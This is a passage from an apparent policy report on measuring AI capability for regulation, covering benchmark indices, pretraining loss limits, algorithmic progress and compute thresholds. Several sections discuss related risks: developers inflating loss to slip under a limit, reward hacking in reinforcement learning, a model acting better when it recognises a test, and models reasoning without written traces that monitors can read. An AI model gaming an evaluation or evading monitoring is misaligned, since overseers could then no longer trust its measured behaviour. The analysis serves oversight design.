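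Combining the sampling errors on GPQA-diamond and HumanEval gives a rough interval for the gap between two models. If the two models' answers have a correlation of 0.5, the 90% interval extends about 0.21 on either side of the measured gap. Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 72B are all within that distance of GPT-4o, so the trial can't show which side of the line they belong on. The proposal has no equivalence margin and no rule for undecided cases. Later methods could help with the uncertainty. For example, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) calculates prediction intervals for models' performance.

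Hobbhahn and colleagues tested robustness by changing the data and checking whether the ranking changed. They measured this with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means 23 pairs have switched order.

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points to the scores gave a tau of 0.97, and 5 points gave 0.91. For 10 points the report gives both 0.72 and 0.82, but only 0.82 is possible for 33 models without ties. Removing models had little effect, and tau still averaged 0.98 when the researchers removed 20 at random. Removing two benchmarks at once gave tau values from 0.80 to 0.88.

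The researchers conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. That is reasonable for a ranking, but a legal test must also put each model on the correct side of a threshold. If only Mistral Large and GPT-4o switched places, tau would still be above 0.99, but new legal duties would apply to Mistral Large. Noise of 2.5 points in each benchmark would lift Mistral Large above a fixed threshold of 0.99 about 35% of the time, even though the overall ranking would hardly change.

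Removing a single benchmark shows the same problem. The last column of this table compares models with GPT-4o using the published weights for the remaining three benchmarks. A full refit would change the weights somewhat and might reverse the closest results.

| Benchmark removed | Kendall's tau | Models that change sides |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.91 | Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini move above |
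| GPQA-diamond | 0.93 | Mistral Large moves above |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.92 | Qwen2.5 72B moves below |
| HumanEval | 0.93 | Mistral Large moves above |

Each removal changes at least one classification, but DeepSeek-V3 stays above the line and Llama 3.1 405B below it every time. The method therefore handles large differences well. For close cases, a regulator should report how often a model crosses the line when the data change, along with the correlation between rankings.

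Hobbhahn and colleagues describe noise of this size as large, probably larger than the effect of adding worked examples to a prompt. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that different testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points, and repeated runs with the same prompt can differ by 1 to 3 points. The proposal's standard testing instructions would remove some of this variation if everyone followed them.

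### Problems in the trial data

The first three components account for 69%, 18% and 6% of the variation in the trial. The combined score therefore leaves out nearly a third of the differences between models, compared with about a fifth in Ruan and colleagues' study. Two models with the same combined score could have quite different strengths.

Faulty test runs may account for part of the 18%. QwQ-32B-Preview, for example, did well on HumanEval but scored less than 3% on each of the other tests. These scores make programming look like a separate ability, but the model may have failed to submit its answers properly on the other tests.

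Other rows are also suspicious. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.6% on GPQA-diamond, well below what guessing would score. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, ahead of DeepSeek-V3. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled a few missing entries with PCA estimates but didn't mark them in the table, so the 73.3% could be an estimate or a testing error. Unusual rows affect every model's score because they change the means, standard deviations and weights.

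The researchers call the trial a proof of concept with many known failures and say a real version would have to be much more rigorous. They also acknowledge that they haven't fully shown how to interpret the components, and that the results depend on which models and benchmarks are in the table. They advise lawmakers to leave room for better methods, but don't address whether theirs is suitable for classifying models as having systemic risk.

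### Which of the benchmarks still work

Most of the proposed benchmarks no longer separate the leading models.

| Benchmark | Best score in the trial | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 97.0% | Saturated |
| MATH-level-5 | 95.2% | Saturated |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.3% | Largely saturated at the frontier, still useful for weaker models |
| GPQA-diamond | 71.7% | Largely saturated at the frontier, still useful for weaker models |
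| SWE-Bench Verified, 50 problems | Not tested | Probably too small to separate the leaders |
| MLE-Bench, reduced version | Not tested | Unclear |

Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval was saturated. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even models with 13 billion parameters can now reach about 94% on MATH-level-5. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond from its index in 2026. Both benchmarks are still informative about a wide range of models, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos include them in the set of five benchmarks that best predicts a model's other scores.

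Pimpale and colleagues forecast in early 2025 that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified by January 2026. At that level, a 50-problem version would leave only six or seven unsolved problems to distinguish the best agents.

The proposal's saturation rule would react too slowly. The three best HumanEval scores in the trial were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so the test would have stayed in the set even though its 164 problems could barely separate those models. Errors in the answer key can also keep every model's score more than a point below 100% indefinitely, although the proposal would let the regulator lower the ceiling to allow for this. It would be safer to remove a benchmark once the differences between the leading models are no larger than the sampling error.

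Saturation also distorts the combined score, because a high score on an easy test can make up for a low score on a harder one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 13-billion-parameter models can reach only about 52% on MMLU-Pro. A model that scored 52% on that test, 94% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval would need only 29% on GPQA-diamond, barely better than guessing, to match GPT-4o's combined score. The 65% minimum on MMLU-Pro would exclude it. A regulator that kept the formula would therefore need to set minimum scores on the harder tests and regularly replace the easier ones.

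## Pretraining loss as a measure of capability

Developers can also compare models by their pretraining loss, which measures how well each model predicts ordinary text at the end of pretraining and requires no benchmark questions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) using pretraining loss to set common limits on AI development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

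### Loss and perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate the loss, a developer takes text that the model didn't see in training, looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

The full name of this loss is cross-entropy loss, and OpenAI publishes it as "log-perplexity". Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation using the example sentence "I really like chocolate". The table applies the calculation to two models, using invented probabilities.

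| Next token | Model A's probability | −ln p | Model B's probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 2.30 | 15% | 1.90 |
| like | 40% | 0.92 | 60% | 0.51 |
| chocolate | 20% | 1.61 | 30% | 1.20 |
| **Loss (average)** | | **1.61** | | **1.20** |
| **Perplexity** | | **5.0** | | **3.3** |

A perplexity of 5 means that model A's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens. Model B predicts better, so its loss and perplexity are lower.

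### Why loss is attractive

Within a family of similar models, loss falls smoothly as training compute grows:

loss = floor + A ÷ computeᵅ

A and α are constants for the family, and the floor is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict. The curve is smooth because loss reflects partial progress. If a model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 10%, its loss falls, but its benchmark score may not change because it will still usually get the token wrong.

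Loss also has no maximum score for the best models to cluster near. Measuring it requires no prompts, tools or token budgets, which avoids most of the elicitation problems that ruined DeepSeek-R1's results in the European trial. And a long text provides millions of tokens on which to measure loss, while GPQA-diamond has only 198 questions.

Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, however, so it is unclear how large an improvement a given fall in loss represents. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 removes a third of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.60, and half of it if the minimum is 0.70.

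Loss reflects how efficiently a model was trained, which a FLOP count does not. DeepSeek's technical report lists the losses of several base models on the Pile, a public collection of text. Llama 3.1 405B has a loss of 0.542 bits per byte and DeepSeek-V3 has 0.548. These losses are almost equal, although the models' training compute differs by a factor of 11.5.

The same thing is happening at the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's disclosures, cites a written statement by the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to Kaplan, this is because better algorithms now drive most of the gains, so loss reflects capability much better than total training compute does.

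### The OpenAI proposal

Pachocki's argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. An ideal compression program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to it, so a model with a lower loss can compress a text into a smaller file. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to about 1.1 bits per token. In Pachocki's view, the other techniques in modern AI mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from training a better compressor.

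He published the losses of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, including an unreleased model from November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, describes the test text as a fixed sample from OpenAI's own codebase. It estimates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

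GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, and the unreleased model has reached 0.732. These losses mean that GPT-4 gave the correct token a 40% probability on average (geometric mean), and the unreleased model gave it 48%.

Pachocki associates GPT-4's loss with the first productive step-by-step reasoning, and losses below 0.8 with major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. He expects more transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reduce its loss from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

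Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until researchers have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Once researchers reached the milestone, the companies would set the next limit in the same way. Pachocki doesn't specify the first limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that he also doesn't name anyone to judge compliance.

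### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan's most important objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table lists the losses and Anthropic index scores that 机器之心 reports from his article, alongside scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Anthropic's index is its own version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI | Epoch AI's public ECI |
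|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places, but the last scores more than 10 points higher than the first on both indexes. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores about 10 points lower. Epoch AI's scores, which don't depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks, put these two models in the same order, and their 90% intervals (131.4 to 139.3 for GPT-4.5 and 143.9 to 148.9 for o3) don't overlap. A limit on how low a model's loss may be, set between the losses of these two models, would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

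In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Some of the gain comes from inference compute, since o3, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasons at length before it answers. Epoch AI estimated that training and thinking time contributed about equally to 3.7 Sonnet's gain. That estimate assumed that the model was 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and the two models' identical losses fit that assumption well.

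Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 scores 26 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, and that a measure of pretraining alone misses "at least half the picture". He still considers such a measure highly useful for tracking one company's models over time.

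Even when loss and capability improve together, the ratio between their changes isn't fixed. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and Anthropic's index rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, and the index rose by 4.8. METR found no matching acceleration in the ECI when the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster in 2026. An assessor therefore can't convert a capability margin of 5 points into a margin in loss.

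The objection rules out using loss alone to compare finished models, but loss still provides information that a capability index can miss. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Two models with equal index scores could differ in this ability, and the one that needs less written reasoning would be harder to monitor.

### Why the two companies' curves can't be compared

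Anthropic's first model, Claude 1, had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, while GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. These losses are not on the same scale, so the lower figure does not show that Claude 1 is the better predictor.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses aren't on the same scale, partly because the two companies measured them on different text. OpenAI used its private codebase, which Anthropic doesn't have. Some texts are much easier to predict than others, and code contains many standard phrases that make it easier to predict.

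The companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one model's tokenizer (the program that splits the text) produces 250 tokens and the other's produces 400, the first model has a loss of 0.80 and the second has 0.50. Dividing by the length of the text instead removes the difference:

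bits per byte = total loss ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Both models then score 0.29. Three OpenAI employees responded to the criticism by saying that the company hadn't made a specific proposal and that such an adjustment would be easy.

Even a single company's curve can have this problem. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer needed 3% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to 0.877 on GPT-4's scale, and the improvement over GPT-4 would be about 0.03 instead of less than 0.01. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text.

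### What a shared hidden text would fix

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one dataset for testing every frontier company's models. Scoring all the models on the same text, in bits per byte, would solve the problems of different texts and tokenizers. Keeping the text secret would prevent companies from training on it, as they could with a public collection like the Pile.

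Someone would still have to decide what the text should contain, and that choice can change which model has the lower loss. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.40 bits per byte on code and 0.80 on prose, while model B has 0.50 and 0.72. On a text that is half code, A has the lower loss, at 0.60 to B's 0.61. On a text that is 30% code, B has the lower loss, at 0.65 to A's 0.68. Loss is weighted just as a benchmark average is, but the weights are harder to see because they depend on the mix of documents.

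A capable base model can also have a high loss on a kind of text it is unfamiliar with. In DeepSeek's table, Qwen2.5 72B has a loss of 0.638 on the Pile, worse than the 0.606 of the older DeepSeek-V2. On Epoch AI's index, Qwen's finished model scores higher, 129.3 to 125.5. Post-training and differences in the pretraining text may each explain part of the reversal.

An assessor would also need each company's base model. Post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to text, so the assessor can't measure pretraining loss on the finished product. Meta and DeepSeek published the base versions of Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, but companies with closed models would have to give the assessor access to theirs.

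### How a developer could shift the loss

A company that wants to stay within a limit based on loss could raise its model's loss on purpose. For example, it could multiply each of the model's predicted probabilities by 0.95 and spread the remainder evenly over all tokens. This would add about 0.05 to the loss, almost twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The most likely token would stay the same, so most benchmark answers would too.

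An auditor could easily find and undo that trick. Larsen and colleagues give a similarly obvious example, a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

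Ordinary engineering decisions are harder to police. Developers usually shrink the size of each training step towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could do less of this before the measurement and make up for it later. It could also train the model to predict several tokens at once, or use a method that doesn't produce next-token probabilities in the usual way. Any of these might have a legitimate purpose, so an auditor would struggle to prove that the company meant to evade the limit.

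Kaplan argues that worsening the loss costs a company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results. This somewhat overstates the difference, since a company can also test a good product with poor settings. But an authority can rerun benchmarks on the product that customers use, whereas only the company has the base model. Davidmanheim partly disagrees, because he thinks pretraining perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible metrics, though trivial to sabotage on a particular dataset.

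### Whether a limit would favour reinforcement learning

According to 机器之心, Kaplan predicts that if companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would apply reinforcement learning intensively to smaller base models, and might move some next-token training into that stage. He considers this more dangerous, because a flaw in how the training rewards answers can teach a model to pursue high scores in unintended ways. Any of the thousands of reinforcement learning environments Anthropic uses could contain such a flaw.

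Kaplan's evidence comes from four Claude models that went through post-training together. In automated audits, the misalignment score fell as the base models got larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. Four models from one company can't show what would happen if several companies reached a limit and changed their methods in response.

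The prediction about incentives is more convincing than the evidence about safety. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 shows how much capability a company can gain while its pretraining loss stays the same. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models might already be good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support a perplexity limit, because it would slow development and companies could add restrictions on post-training later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, and could advance very quickly once it was lifted or broken.

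Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models. He would also track how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

### Loss and distilled models

Pretraining loss reflects distillation only if the student learned from its teacher during pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 learned from a model in the R1 series during post-training, so an assessor who relied on its pretraining loss would underestimate the model. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the original DeepSeek-V3 of December 2024 was about 4 points ahead of Llama 3.1 405B, although the base models had nearly the same loss on the Pile. In an older set of Epoch AI's scores, the updated DeepSeek-V3 of March 2025 was almost 9 points ahead.

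A developer can also use the teacher during pretraining. If the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, its loss on ordinary text should fall directly. If it trains on text that the teacher wrote, it will probably predict similar machine-written text very well, but may improve less on human writing that covers more styles and subjects. A hidden test text should therefore contain little or no material written by likely teachers.

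A low loss on a suitable text is good evidence of a strong base model, however the developer achieved it. A high loss is weak evidence that the finished model falls short of the frontier, because reinforcement learning or training on a teacher model's outputs may have added abilities after the loss was measured. An assessor can therefore treat a low loss as a reason to test a model thoroughly, but shouldn't skip the tests just because the loss is high.

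## How algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed

When the Biden administration introduced a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in an October 2023 executive order, no model on the market had used that much compute, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Training methods have improved since then. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a developer could now match a 10²⁶ FLOP model built with 2023 methods using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. If it fell by a factor of six each year, 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough. Published estimates support both rates, and some are much higher.

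The rate of algorithmic progress is the factor by which the training compute for a fixed capability falls in a year:

compute needed after t years = compute needed now ÷ rateᵗ

### Deriving the sixfold estimate

Nobody can observe the rate directly. Researchers usually work out how much of the improvement in models came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues did this with the capability scale that later became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the equation

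capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data.

1. **Estimate k.** Within a family trained by one recipe, b is the same for every model, so differences in capability come from compute. The average k for the LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families was 0.168. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 0.39 units, or 9 ECI points.
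2. **Calculate b for each model.** Subtracting k × ln(training compute) from a model's capability leaves b. Among models at the capability frontier, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year, or about 7 ECI points.
3. **Convert the rise in b into compute.** If b rises by Δb, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, and the ratio of old to new compute is e^(Δb ÷ k). This gives e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = e^1.77, or about 6.

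On these figures, a model trained with the same compute as the reference model but released nine months later would typically score more than 5 ECI points higher. With the same methods, a 5-point gain takes about 3.5 times as much training compute.

### Why the range runs from 1 to 50

The sixfold estimate depends heavily on k, which differs between the three families.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
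|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. Growing compute then explains less of the improvement in frontier models, so b must have risen faster. A developer without better methods would also have needed much more compute to make the same gain.

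Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but couldn't explain it. They believed Meta had not distilled the smaller models. But Meta did use the largest model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, which would have narrowed the gaps within the family and lowered k. If that explains the result, the estimate of 20 is too high.

Other methods in the same paper also gave scattered results. Fitting one line to all models, whatever their recipe, gave a rate of 2.7 at the capability frontier. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit counts some of the gains from methods as gains from compute. A regression on compute and release date together gave 20. Ho and colleagues also looked for later models that reached a given capability with less compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of between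 2 and 400 per year, with a median of about 10.

Two models are too few to establish a rate. Extrapolating from the compute gap between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which were released five months apart, would mean that the compute needed falls by a factor of more than 300 a year. In a more extreme example from Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, the yearly factor would be 5¹², or about 240 million.

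### Estimates from other data

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an earlier study led by Anson Ho, measured how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predict text, rather than how they score on benchmarks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study's main result was that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The study left out gains from post-training, as does any measure based on pretraining loss.

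Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of compute, release period and developer:

ln[score ÷ (1 − score)] = β × ln(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Between the first period (late 2022 to autumn 2023) and the last (mid-2024 to early 2025), the improvement shared by all developers had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. This is about 3.5-fold per year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods.

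Models differ widely around that average. Even after allowing for the developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. The least compute any major developer used to score about 24% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period, or nearly 8,000-fold with smaller developers included.

A compute threshold meant to catch every model of a given capability has to be based on how much compute the most efficient developers need, so lowering it at the shared rate of 3.5 would leave it too high. The 8,000-fold figure is also a poor guide, because it applies to a very low score and some developers probably had help from a stronger teacher model. At the top of the range, Mertens and colleagues found that compute still explained 80% to 90% of performance.

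### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this assumption. The researchers removed improvements from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements had cut the compute needed by less than half.

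They also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. With all the tested improvements, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers would bring the total gain to about 76-fold. Ho's 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

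Much of the difference may come from gains that appear only in large training runs. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8 times to 29 times as the researchers compared them at lower losses, which take more compute to reach. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives three contributions:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers | 352 |
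| Better balance between parameters and training text | 3.7 |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6 |
| **All together** | **about 3,360** |

This is about 2.1 times a year. The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The study also covers no methods introduced after 2023.

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline architecture. Suppose developers train mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute every year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% each year, because the gap widens with scale. They stay about twice as efficient as dense Transformers at every scale, so the measured rate of progress against that baseline is zero. A statement that efficiency triples every year therefore means little without the baseline and the amount of compute. The European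 threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the American one of 10²⁶ might need different rates.

Past rates of algorithmic progress may also reflect what developers were trying to achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they were planning large runs, and that a lasting limit on compute could lead them to methods that make better use of small runs. A legal threshold could have a similar but weaker effect, since developers would benefit from getting more capability out of a run just below it.

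Reviews of this evidence give different ranges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an improvement of 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites 3 to 60 times.

### Falling prices are a different measure

The price of using AI has fallen faster than most estimates of training efficiency would lead one to expect. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on GPQA-diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

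These are prices for inference, and they can fall without any change in training compute. Suppose a developer halves a model's parameters and doubles its training text, and the new model is as capable as the old one. Training compute stays the same under the formula of six operations per parameter per token, but the new model is cheaper to run because it needs half as much arithmetic for each token of an answer.

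Prices also depend on hardware and profit margins. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both influences in *The Price of Progress*. They combined benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year among the models offering the best value. They then looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After adjusting for hardware improvements, they found that prices fell by a factor of about 3 per year, which they attribute to algorithms. For GPQA-diamond, the factor is 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

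This threefold fall is in the compute needed to *use* a model at a given level of capability. It is close to several estimates for training but doesn't confirm them, because distillation and smaller models can reduce inference compute much more than training compute.

The rate also varies with the level of performance and how recently models first reached it. Across all models, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA-diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up.

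The choice of benchmarks can greatly change a price trend. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a quality-adjusted price index that fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of leaked questions hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the yearly trend by 0.49 log points. An estimate of training efficiency could have the same weakness, since it also depends on the size of the gaps between models as well as their order.

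### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today to reach some capability that worries lawmakers. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to reach the same capability later.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
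| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |
| 20 times | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.8 years |

At any of these rates, a developer could be below the American threshold within a year. At 6 times a year, it could also avoid the European presumption after about 15 months. If lawmakers mistakenly used the 13-fold fall in prices, they would set the threshold at 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP after two years, about a nineteenth of the figure for a threefold rate.

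The line would have to be lower still to include every model *comparable* to the original one. With a margin of 5 ECI points, and the compute needed falling by a factor of 6 each year, the line after two years would be about 8 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 2.8 × 10²⁴.

*The Closing Window* also warns that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. No compute threshold would help if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model.

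### More models above the line

Developers are also using more compute, so more models exceed a fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP under three scenarios.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
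| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Its median scenario assumes that the compute used for the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year and that the number of notable models grows by 18% a year. The projection includes only models that are highly cited, widely used or otherwise notable. It counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because they share a pretraining run, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

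Evidence from 2026 is mixed on how quickly the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP will grow. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. But that money also pays for inference and experiments, and Anthropic says most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. The number of models above that threshold could therefore grow more slowly than the median projection, even while total spending keeps rising.

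Whether a threshold should move up or down depends on its purpose. If lawmakers want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, they would need to lower a 10²⁶ threshold to 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, with efficiency tripling each year. If they want to cover only the few largest models, they would need to raise it to 2.1 × 10²⁷, about 190 times the lowered threshold, with training compute growing by a factor of 4.6 each year. The FRONTIER Act would let its regulator make only the second kind of change.

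### Indexing a threshold

Lawmakers could write a formula into law that lowers the threshold automatically each year, much as some laws adjust payments for inflation. They would first have to choose a reference capability and a fixed version of the scale used to measure it. They would also have to decide whether to follow average developers or the most efficient ones. The formula would need a rate of progress measured near the threshold, since small training runs may be a poor guide to large ones. The law would also have to count compute the same way as the study that estimated the rate. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, for example, so their central rate doesn't describe how quickly a developer could reach the same capability by distilling a strong model.

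Errors in the rate would then compound. Rates of 2× and 6× a year both have support, and the thresholds they produce differ by a factor of 3 after one year and 27 after three. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the third year would be covered at the higher rate but exempt at the lower one. The developer could reasonably object that its legal duties depended on which Llama family a researcher had used to estimate k.

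A regulator could avoid forecasting by regularly checking how little compute recent models had used to reach the reference capability. With Llama 3.1 405B as the reference in December 2024, it would have found that DeepSeek-V3 was at least comparable and had been trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission could use such a result to amend its threshold by delegated act. However, the regulator would need compute figures that leading developers increasingly keep private, and would have to decide whether one unusually efficient model justified a lower threshold for everyone.

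## How distillation separates capability from compute

A distilled model gains some of its teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. How much it gains depends partly on what the developer has it copy.

### Copying probabilities or copying text

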